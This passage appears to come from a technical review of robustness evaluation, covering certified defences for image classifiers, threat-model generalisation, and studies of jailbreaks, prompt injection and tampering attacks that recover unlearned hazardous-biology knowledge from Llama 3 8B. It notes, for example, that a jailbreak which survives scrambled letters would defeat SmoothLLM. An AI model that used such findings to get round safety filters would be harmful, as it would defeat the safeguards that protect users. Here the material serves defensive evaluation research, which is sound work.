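A second kind of certificate, which needs no sampling, comes from building the network so that its output can never change by more than $K$ times the change in its input. If a two-category classifier decides by the sign of its output $f(x)$, its answer cannot change within a radius of $|f(x)|/K$ around $x$. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. The table compares their best results with those for smoothing in 2019. They trained the CIFAR-10 network on synthetic images as well as real ones.

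| Method | Pictures | $L_2$ radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | 1 | 57 | 37 |

The best earlier network of this kind in the comparison by Hu and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 14.2 per cent at a radius of 1, so 22.4 per cent is a large improvement. It is still well below what smoothing achieved seven years earlier, though smoothing needs many more calculations per picture and has a small chance of error. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* likewise finds that smoothing has so far scaled best. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a version that certifies pictures almost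 ten times faster than standard smoothing.

These guarantees come with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. DINOv2 classifies 86 per cent of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 57 per cent for the better LipNeXt network. The LipNeXt network's guaranteed accuracy is 41 per cent against an attacker who can change a thousand pixel values by about one brightness step each.

Other theorems extend certificates to more kinds of alteration. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers have adapted smoothing to other $L_p$ limits and to geometric changes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) cites a proof by Croce and Hein that certificates for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ together yield one for every other $L_p$ limit. Test suites lack a premise like this, which lets results for two kinds of alteration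 support a conclusion about others that nobody tested.

### Defining the set by what people can see

A stated set could also be much broader than a ball around the pixel values. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, propose covering every alteration that people cannot see, whether it changes colours, shapes or individual pixels. Nobody has a formula for human perception, so they substitute a distance called LPIPS. It passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal signals, $\phi$:

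$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2 .$$

The attacker may use any picture whose distance from the original is at most $\epsilon$. To check LPIPS against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were the same, testing seven types of attack at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated closely with the share of people who noticed a difference ($r = 0.94$). But this correlation is between averages, and an attacker can look for individual pictures on which LPIPS and human judgement disagree.

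Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on attacks that stay within an LPIPS limit. On ImageNet-100, the resulting classifier labelled 32.5 per cent of images correctly whichever of the five other attacks was used ($L_2$, $L_\infty$, JPEG, spatial distortion or recolouring), and it had trained on none of them. The figure was 12.3 per cent after training against $L_2$ and 0.5 per cent after training against $L_\infty$. Training against a broad threat model can therefore protect against many narrower attacks at once.

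It came without a proof, however. Laidlaw and colleagues could search the perceptual set only approximately during training, and their strongest perceptual attack reduced the same classifier to 2.4 per cent accuracy. Testing only on the five narrower attacks would have greatly overstated its robustness within its own threat model. The perceptual set also excludes stickers, which are visible but do not change what the picture shows.

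### From a known threat model to an unknown one

Certificates and perceptual training require someone to define the attacker's set of inputs in advance. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask what a developer can conclude when that set is unspecified and larger than the one used in training. A threat model $N$ gives, for each input $x$, the set $N(x)$ of inputs the attacker may use in its place. The developer trains against a source threat model $S$, while the attacker uses a target threat model $T$. The attacker counts as unforeseen if $T$ contains everything in $S$ and more.

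A classifier's adversarial risk is its average loss when the attacker makes the worst allowed choice for each input,

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y),$$

where $y$ is the correct category and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the classifier is. $\hat{L}_N(f)$ is the same average over the $m$ training examples. The developer can estimate $\hat{L}_S(f)$ but needs to know $L_T(f)$. Dai and colleagues call the difference between them the generalisation gap and divide it in two:

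$$L_T(f) - \hat{L}_S(f) = \underbrace{L_T(f) - L_S(f)}_{\text{stronger attacker}} + \underbrace{L_S(f) - \hat{L}_S(f)}_{\text{new examples}} .$$

Suppose the loss is 0.40 on the training examples under $S$, 0.45 on new examples under $S$, and 1.05 on new examples under $T$. The gap from the first loss to the last is 0.65. Switching to new examples adds 0.05, which more training data would reduce. Switching to the stronger attacker adds the other 0.60, which more data of the same kind may not reduce at all.

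The formal definition limits both parts. Let $f$ be the classifier that a training method produces from $S$ and $m$ examples. The method generalises to unforeseen attacks with error $\epsilon(T,m)$ and failure probability $\delta$ if there are quantities $\epsilon_1(m)$ and $\epsilon_2(T,m)$, adding up to no more than $\epsilon(T,m)$, such that for any distribution of data and every target $T$

$$\Pr[L_S(f) \le \hat{L}_S(f) + \epsilon_1(m)] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \Pr[L_T(f) \le L_S(f) + \epsilon_2(T,m)] \ge 1-\delta .$$

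The error $\epsilon_2$ depends on $T$ because no method can withstand an attacker without limits, and the definition allows the error to be infinite when $T$ includes such an attacker. If $\epsilon_2$ were always infinite, every method would satisfy the condition on $T$, so the definition is useful only if someone can show that the error is small for threat models that matter.

Dai and colleagues do this by looking at how far an attacker can move a network's internal features. They split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a final step $g$ that turns features into an answer. The variation of $h$ is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed inputs, averaged over the data:

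$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2) \rVert_2 .$$

The worst input under $S$ is also allowed under $T$, so the features of the worst inputs under the two threat models differ on average by at most $V(h,T)$. If the final step magnifies differences by at most $\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}$ and the loss magnifies them by at most $\rho$, then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}\,V(h,T).$$

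The developer cannot measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, but can bound it in terms of $V(h,S)$ if an expansion function $s$ exists. This is an increasing function with $s(0)=0$ that approaches zero as its input does and satisfies $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor the network could learn. The bound then becomes $\rho\,\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}\,s(V(h,S))$, and the developer can lower it by reducing the variation under $S$.

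Suppose the input is a single number that $h$ multiplies by a positive weight $w$. The source attacker can shift the number by 0.1 in either direction, and the target attacker can shift it by 0.3. The source and target variations are $0.2w$ and $0.6w$, so $s(v) = 3v$ works for every $w$. With $\rho = \sigma_{\mathcal{G}} = 1$ and $w = 2$, the target attacker can add at most 1.2 to the loss. Training that reduces $w$ to 0.5 lowers this limit to 0.3, even if the developer doesn't know about the target attacker.

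The input could also have a second number, which only the target attacker can change, again by 0.3 in either direction. For example, the first number could be a picture's brightness and the second its angle. A feature extractor that ignores brightness and doubles the angle has no variation under $S$ and a variation of 1.2 under $T$. Since $s(0)$ must be 0, no expansion function exists. Training on brightness alone therefore cannot guarantee anything about rotation, however much it reduces variation under $S$.

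### Training to reduce variation

Dai and colleagues turned the bound into a training method by adding the variation under $S$, weighted by $\lambda$, to the usual loss. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where $\lambda = 0$ is ordinary adversarial training. The last column counts pictures that the network classifies correctly under all of the following: the training attack, stronger $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, spatial distortion and recolouring.

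| Training attack | $\lambda$ | Unaltered pictures (%) | Training attack (%) | Training attack and spatial distortion (%) | All attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 0 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| $L_2$ | 1 | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0 | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| $L_\infty$ | 0.5 | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

Reducing variation helped most against spatial distortion, which neither training attack resembles. It also lowered the $L_\infty$ model's accuracy on unaltered pictures by about ten points. Even the better models failed on more than 87 per cent of pictures when the attacker could choose any of the attacks. When Dai and colleagues added the method to perceptual training, accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8 to 30.8 per cent without reducing accuracy on unaltered pictures.

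The theorem inspired these classifiers but does not certify them. Dai and colleagues proved that an expansion function exists for $L_p$ attacks when the feature extractor is linear and responds to changes in every direction, with no extreme differences in strength. They do not know whether one exists for neural networks. In 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 for each training attack, the variation under four larger $L_p$ targets always stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. But an expansion function has to hold for every feature extractor the network could learn, not only those someone has trained. They also acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack. The table is therefore further evidence from attacks that other researchers had already published.

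*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) uses a simplified model to prove a similar result for language models under attacks that add material to the end of a prompt. If the model trains on additions of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and the attacker uses additions of length $M_{\text{test}}$, the bound depends on $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so doubling the training length compensates for a fourfold increase in the attack length. The bound covers longer attacks of the same kind but not other kinds of jailbreak.

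### Guarantees that require access to the attacker

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives guarantees for training methods that interact with an attacker, without assuming which alterations the attacker can use. The guarantees depend on the kind of interaction.

The strongest guarantee requires a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either returns an allowed alteration that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. With this oracle, a method can learn a robust classifier from a given class exactly when the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that someone choosing examples one at a time can force on the best possible learner, provided some classifier in the class fits all the examples. Suppose the classifier is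 a cut-off at one of 1,024 points on a line. If the learner always guesses with the majority of the remaining cut-offs, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If the cut-off can be any real number, there is no limit to the number of mistakes, so the dimension is infinite.

The developer no longer needs to know the set of allowed alterations, but as Montasser and colleagues point out, whoever programs the oracle would have to build that set in. They add that a perfect search is usually impractical, even for simple sets.

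With an imperfect attacker, like the search programs developers use in practice, the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same, unchanged attacker. Montasser and colleagues also consider developers who update a classifier while a real attacker is trying to fool it. Here the attacker can adapt, but the developer must see each successful attack and its correct label. They can then bound the total number of successful attacks. This is their only guarantee that covers previously unknown attacks, and it allows some of them to succeed. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a system where one failure could be disastrous.

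### Certificates for prompts

Text is harder to certify than images. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the normally distributed noise in Cohen and colleagues' proof has no direct equivalent for words because two words, unlike two shades of grey, have nothing halfway between them.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes SmoothLLM as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. If each copy independently has an 80 per cent chance of disabling the jailbreak, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least six of eleven copies will do so.

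The proof, set out in full in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the jailbreak is $k$-unstable, meaning it stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. This is plausible for the near-gibberish strings that automated searches produce, but a role-play or a persuasive argument would often still work after a few misspellings. Cohen and colleagues' certificate limits how far the attacker may alter the picture, whereas this one depends on how fragile the attack is, which the defender cannot know for an unseen attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* weakens the assumption so that changing $k$ characters only has to make the jailbreak unlikely to work.

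A certificate for all prompts with the same meaning would need a measure of distance between meanings, and researchers have not agreed on one. Counting changed characters is a poor measure because translating "What colour do red and blue make?" into French changes nearly every word but preserves the meaning, while adding "not" to an instruction changes only a few characters and reverses it. A distance could instead be based on a language model's internal signals, much as LPIPS uses an image model's signals to compare pictures, but it would be wrong wherever the language model misjudges meaning.

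### Who chooses the assumption?

Bounds are open to the same complaint as curated suites, because somebody has to choose the set of alterations they cover. Convenience also influences that choice. Montasser and colleagues say that researchers often use simple sets partly because their training methods require an explicit definition, although they care about alterations that look natural or that people cannot see. With smoothing, the noise used in the proof also determines the set. An $L_2$ ball describes what real attackers do no better than Kang and colleagues' core eight attacks.

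The expansion function has a different weakness. It depends on $T$, so nobody can check that it exists for an attack that nobody has named. Correlations between scores on known attacks might suggest that it exists but could not prove it. Once someone names the attack, the developer can test the classifier against it directly and needs the bound less.

Proponents reply that critics can dispute an assumption only if it is stated. Anyone who reads that the perceptual threat model excludes stickers knows not to rely on it for road signs. The definition of $k$-instability was precise enough for later researchers to call it unrealistic and replace it. Relying on a high score from a curated suite also means assuming that the next attack will resemble those in the suite, but without a definition of resemblance.

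This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not make them true, and the designers of a test suite could write theirs down too. For small pixel changes, the stated set describes exactly what the attacker may do, so the certificate settles whether an attack can succeed. For jailbreaks, the assumption is the part most likely to fail. Publishing it at least shows an adaptive attacker what to try, which for SmoothLLM is a jailbreak that still works with a few of its letters scrambled.

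## Do results on tested attacks predict results on untested ones?

A good score on a suite supports a claim about other attacks if the same few weaknesses cause most failures. A model without those weaknesses would resist both tested and untested attacks, and a small suite could show that a model lacks them. If each attack exploits a different weakness, resisting one doesn't help predict whether a model will resist another. Researchers look for shared weaknesses by running many attacks on many models and checking whether the models that resist one attack also tend to resist the others.

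A simple model makes the question precise. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of model $i$ under attack $j$, and suppose that

$$s_{ij} = m_j + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{jk}\, z_{ik} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the average score under attack $j$, $z_{ik}$ is model $i$'s strength in respect $k$, $w_{jk}$ is how much that strength helps against attack $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. If failures have few causes, both $K$ and the remainders are small.

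Suppose scores under two attacks depend on one cause, with weights of 10 and 8, and the average score under each attack is 50. A model that scores 70 under the first attack has a strength of 2, so it should score 66 under the second. This prediction uses the second attack's weight, which someone can learn only by running that attack on other models. Under a new attack with a weight of zero, the same model would score no better than average. Finding few causes behind known attacks helps to predict how a known attack will affect a new model, but an attack that nobody has run may depend on something else.

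### Eleven attacks on versions of one language model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran eleven attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Each version had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. Five of the attacks change the prompt, and the other six tamper with the model by altering its internal signals or its weights. Users of a hosted chatbot cannot tamper with it, but Che and colleagues thought that tampering might reveal weaknesses that a future prompt could exploit. They compare this to testing a building under a heavier load than it will have to carry.

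Che and colleagues recorded how far each attack raised each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten subject. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of attacks that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. In a second experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, three combinations accounted for 96 per cent. The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms.

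The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the analysis did not put the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with large effects counted for more. Suppose the effects of eleven attacks were uncorrelated across models, with a standard deviation of 10 points for two attacks and 2 points for the other nine. Three combinations would still account for 86 per cent of the variation. In the real data, two attacks that retrain the model on relevant text likewise had much larger effects than most, and the leading combination mainly separates those two from the rest. The second experiment had only nine models, which can differ in at most eight independent ways. In the first, 64 of the 65 models were snapshots from eight training runs, so they were not independent cases.

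The direct comparisons between attacks are more informative. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions for the original model and the best snapshot from four of the unlearning methods. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
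| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Representation rerouting appeared to have removed the knowledge almost completely when tested only with prompt attacks, but tampering recovered nearly all of it. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. An evaluator could therefore use retraining as a cautious estimate of what an untried prompt might achieve, but this standard is so cautious that almost every model fails it. TAR was the only method that mostly resisted retraining, and its models often could not write fluently.

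Che and colleagues also tried an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers building the defences, so it resembles an unknown attack more closely than a published one does. Retraining still matched or beat the secret attack on 60 of the 65 models, but the correlations between tampering and prompt attacks fell. Only pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights, and retraining on unrelated text still predicted the secret attack's success well.

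They also tested how well a few attacks together could predict the worst result from any prompt attack. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77, so the predictions accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation. Allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation to 0.83, or about 69 per cent of the variation. The best sets of predictors usually came from several attack families, as one would expect if failures had a few causes rather than one. However, all the models descend from Llama 3 8B and might share weaknesses that other models lack.

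### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks on 706 classifiers

Image research offers a much larger sample. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 classifiers in *OODRobustBench*, most of them adversarially trained against $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ attacks. For each model, they compared accuracy against the training attack with accuracy against six other attacks. Two of the six were also $L_p$ attacks, one with a larger limit and one with a different kind of limit. The other four were recolouring, spatial distortion and two attacks limited by a perceptual distance like the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed.

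They fitted a straight line to the scores for each pair of attacks and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score that the line explains from the other. Between $L_p$ attacks, $R^2$ was above 0.7 in every setting. For CIFAR-10 models trained against $L_\infty$, the $R^2$ between $L_\infty$ scores and scores on spatial distortion or the stronger perceptual attack was close to zero, so $L_\infty$ results were almost no help in predicting results on those two. Recolouring is also not an $L_p$ attack, but its results followed $L_\infty$ results well, perhaps because both attacks change pixel values without moving anything in the picture.

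Within the same data, how well results on one attack predict results on another therefore depends on which attacks one compares. An evaluator who had tested only $L_p$ attacks would have found strong correlations between all of them and might have concluded that robustness has a single cause.

Even where scores on familiar and unfamiliar attacks rise together, they may rise at very different rates. Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical model with perfect accuracy against its training attack. For CIFAR-10, they predicted that such a model would average 52 per cent accuracy against the six unfamiliar attacks if trained against $L_\infty$, and 35 per cent if trained against $L_2$. This extrapolates far beyond any existing model, but it suggests that better performance on familiar attacks would not be enough to make models robust to unfamiliar ones.

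Some models depart from the line by a wide margin. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five of the $L_\infty$-trained models.

| Training method | Training attack (%) | Average over six unfamiliar attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BDM, large network | 70.7 | 35.8 |
| AS, two networks combined | 69.5 | 46.7 |
| DyART | 64.7 | 37.0 |
| HE | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 52.6 | 26.5 |

BDM leads HE by 17 points on the familiar attack and trails it by 10 on the unfamiliar ones. HE and TRADES look almost equal on the familiar attack but are 20 points apart on the others. To identify such cases, Li and colleagues subtract the score that the line predicts from the score a model achieves:

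$$R'(f) = R_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(R_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the fitted line. HE was about 16 points above it. The method that Dai and colleagues designed to reduce variation in a network's features also did better than the line predicted, despite a lower score on the familiar attack. Larger networks did the opposite. Their scores improved on both kinds of attack, but much more on the familiar one, so they fell further below the line.

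These exceptions are encouraging for defence research because they show that training methods can improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks separately from robustness to tested ones. They also make the line less reliable for predicting how a new method will perform, because it was fitted to existing methods and describes what they have in common, while a new method is interesting mainly for how it differs from them.

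### Jailbreaks with parts in common

Language models may be a more hopeful case, since many jailbreaks visibly share components. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) broke 13 jailbreak techniques down into 21 basic operations, such as translating a request or replacing some of its words. These operations resemble the primitives in h4rm3l, but Pu and colleagues used them for defence. They trained models to look for the operations in a prompt, work out what the request would be without them, and refuse if it was harmful.

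If the dictionary is close to complete, a defence has far fewer things to learn. The 21 operations can form 210 pairs and 1,330 sets of three, but a model that could recognise each operation whatever it was combined with would not need to see every combination. A jailbreak published next year might then be only a new combination of familiar operations.

Pu and colleagues tested the defence on seven attacks. They classed three from 2024 as seen, because the dictionary largely covers them, and the other four as unseen. On the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the defence cut the average success rate of seen attacks from 67 per cent to 0.7 per cent, and that of unseen attacks from 92 per cent to 4.2 per cent. It was somewhat weaker against unseen attacks but still stopped them most of the time. With R2D, another defence, seen attacks succeeded 7 per cent of the time and unseen ones 29 per cent. Part of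 R2D's decline is due to the unseen attacks being stronger, since they also succeeded more often against the undefended model.

The results are consistent with attacks sharing parts, but four new attacks are a small sample, and nobody had adapted them to this defence. An attacker who knew the dictionary would look for an operation it lacks. The second stage of Pu and colleagues' training rewards the model for proposing operations outside the dictionary, so they evidently expect some to exist. Even if the model can recover a request after any single operation, a long chain of operations could still hide it.

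Other evidence concerns whether the same jailbreaks work on different models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models, with ten responses to each prompt. To measure how similar two models are, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that each model represented as most similar to it. Two models count as similar if these lists overlap heavily.

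For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak's average strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was always fairly good for similar models, but ranged from poor to good for dissimilar ones. They then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. This made the two models represent prompts more similarly, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator worked better on the original, even though the imitator had never seen how the original answered harmful requests.

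Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. If so, many jailbreaks may have a common cause. But the experiment shows only that the same jailbreak can work on several models, and a suite's users want to know whether a model will resist jailbreaks they haven't tested. Two similar models could fail under the same 12 of the 33 strategies and resist the other 21, and users still wouldn't know how either would respond to a thirty-fourth. The finding is more useful for choosing tests, because a jailbreak that has broken a similar model is worth including in the suite.

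### Robustness that depends on resemblance

A model can do well on a held-out test because the test resembles its training data, even if developers have removed every exact match. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed this with image corruptions. Developers often prepare classifiers for ImageNet-C by training them on altered pictures, leaving out the test's own fifteen corruptions. In one small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies of the same image. None of the alterations was a blur, but overlaid copies look blurred, and the classifier became much better at recognising pictures with motion blur. Training on altered colours did not produce this improvement.

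To measure resemblance, they represent an alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it makes to the internal signals of a standard network. The distance from a set of training alterations $A$ to a corruption $c$ is

$$d(A,c) = \min_{a \in A} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)] \big\rVert ,$$

so only the closest alteration counts. They chose the minimum because a classifier needs few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels, the error on noisy pictures stayed low until the share of noise in training was almost zero.

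They then trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic alterations. For twelve of ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions, but not for brightness, the distance and the error rate had a rank correlation above 0.6. Classifiers therefore tended to do better on corruptions that resembled the alterations they were trained on.

If resemblance explains the gains on ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in it. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C, adjusting their strengths so that an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets. They fixed this procedure before looking at any training method's results. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, and the last two columns show how much each method improved on ordinary training. The DeepAugment model came from an earlier paper, which used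 somewhat different training settings.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error (%) | New set error (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new set of corruptions, AugMix kept about three-fifths of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and three of ImageNet-C's corruptions are also kinds of noise. AugMix combines many alterations, so it is more likely to include one that resembles an unforeseen corruption. Five other models that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline,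 which suggests that the new set was not simply harder.

Even the results on the new set depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of the ten, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, against 57.4 for ordinary training. AugMix would still have had a modest advantage, at 54.3. The corruptions are also random, and nobody searched for the most damaging versions, so the results may understate how much robustness depends on resemblance when an attacker is involved.

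Studies of language models have found similar limits. In HarmBench, training against one family of automated attacks helped less against attacks that work differently. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2026 study of prompt injection in which researchers added attacks, mostly variations on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of an unseen family of attacks then rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Damianakis and Psounis also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that training to recognise injections in tool results made early versions of the model more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted.

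Here, training that improved resistance to some attacks reduced resistance to others. This goes beyond a weak correlation, which would mean only that resistance to one attack poorly predicts resistance to another. A developer who measured only the attacks used in training would have recorded progress in both cases.

### Leaving out one family at a time

Testing on new examples of familiar attacks cannot show how a defence handles an unfamiliar family. Leave-one-family-out testing is designed to show this. For a filter that detects jailbreaks, it has five steps:

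1. Sort the known attacks into families by mechanism, before looking at any results.
2. Choose one family and remove every example of it from the training data, and from the data used to set the filter's threshold.
3. Train the filter on the remaining families.
4. Measure how many attacks from the missing family it detects, and how many harmless prompts it wrongly flags.
5. Repeat the process for every family and report each result, along with the average and the minimum.

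Each round trains a different filter, so the results describe a training method rather than the filter a company finally deploys. A company would normally train the deployed filter on every family it knows.

The result depends on how evaluators divide attacks into families. Suppose they test a filter on the same jailbreaks sorted in two ways. The first treats all disguised spellings as one family. The second treats three kinds of disguised spelling as separate families, although a filter that has learned two of them can easily recognise the third. The table shows the share of attacks this hypothetical filter detects when each family is left out of training.

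| Family left out | Four families | Six families |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 50% | 50% |
| Persuasion | 40% | 40% |
| False situation | 40% | 40% |
| All disguised spelling | 30% | – |
| Disguised spelling A | – | 90% |
| Disguised spelling B | – | 90% |
| Disguised spelling C | – | 90% |
| Average | 40% | 66.7% |
| Minimum | 30% | 40% |

Splitting one family raises the average from 40 to almost 67 per cent and the minimum from 30 to 40, although the attacks and the training method are unchanged. When the evaluators leave out disguise A, the filter still learns from disguises B and C, so the test never measures how it would handle disguised spelling if it had never seen any. The finer division hides the filter's worst weakness, even though it looks more thorough because it has more families and more rounds of testing.

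Holding out a whole dataset at a time has the same flaw if the datasets share prompts or close variants of them, which is likely when their makers draw on the same published jailbreaks. Holding out everything published after a certain date also has this flaw, since many new attacks are revisions of old ones.

Evaluators can reduce this leakage by checking for families that are nearly duplicates. Mintun and colleagues' distance can help find them, although by that measure one new kind of noise was dissimilar to impulse noise even though the two were conceptually alike. The overlapping score of Laugros and colleagues is more direct, but it requires training a model for every distortion. Evaluators should remove similar families from the training data together. Where a taxonomy has several levels, they can repeat the test at each one. With PIAtlas, they could leave out a single sub-technique,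 then a whole technique, then a whole class. A sharp fall in performance between levels would show that the defence had relied on close relatives of the missing attack.

Mintun and colleagues recommend separating training, tuning and test alterations the way researchers usually separate data, with dissimilar alterations in each group. They note that the tuning corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the test corruptions for this purpose. ImageNet-UA has the same problem with Whirlpool and Elastic.

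Careful grouping makes the test harder but also leaves fewer independent results. In the example, the four families give four results, from 30 to 50 per cent, which are too few to predict much about a fifth family.

### Correlations that reflect general quality

Two attacks can have correlated results without exploiting the same weakness. A more accurate classifier tends to do better under almost any conditions, so its scores on unrelated attacks rise together. Statisticians check for this with a partial correlation, which measures what remains of a relationship after removing the influence of a third quantity. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between results on attacks $A$ and $B$, and $Q$ is accuracy on unaltered pictures, then

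$$r_{AB\cdot Q} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AQ}\,r_{BQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AQ}^2)(1-r_{BQ}^2)}} .$$

Suppose results on $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.72, and their correlations with ordinary accuracy are 0.9 and 0.8. The numerator is then $0.72 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0$, so the correlation between $A$ and $B$ is fully explained by both attacks doing less harm to classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy.

Controlling for ordinary accuracy can reverse a conclusion about robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradual changes in conditions, found that larger models kept more of their accuracy. After controlling for ordinary accuracy, the partial correlation between size and accuracy under changed conditions was negative, at −0.358 for one family of models. The larger models were more robust because their ordinary accuracy was higher. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural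 Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that ordinary accuracy predicts results well on some tests and poorly on others. Across 20 adversarially trained networks, accuracy on ImageNet-C closely followed ordinary accuracy. The networks did worse than their ordinary accuracy implied on ObjectNet, which shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

Language models seem to have a similar general factor. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 79 models' answers to prompts in eleven harmful categories and one harmless category. They predicted each model's attack success rate from the rates of the five models whose answers were most similar. Answers in any category helped predict success rates in the others, and answers to harmless prompts helped about as much as those in a typical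 harmful category. Helm and colleagues suggest that the method detects a "general behavioral posture" rather than a weakness on a particular subject.

This can save evaluators a lot of work. Combining similarity with a new model's results on 50 prompts, instead of 2,622, was enough to identify most of the models in the most vulnerable quarter. But the categories are subjects, such as fraud or violence, and all the attack prompts came from one collection. The study shows that a model that answers dangerous questions on one subject often answers them on another. It does not test whether a model that resists role-play also resists an encoded request.

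If better models really are harder to attack in every way, then general model quality is one of the common causes that would let a suite support wider claims, and evaluators would be wrong to remove its influence. But correlations that come from quality can stop holding when a developer adds a defence. Suppose that among ordinary models, resistance to role-play and resistance to encoded requests both rise with quality. A filter that blocks only role-play will raise the first score and leave the second unchanged, so predicting from the earlier correlation would overestimate the model's resistance to encoded requests.

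### Using a correlation to make a claim

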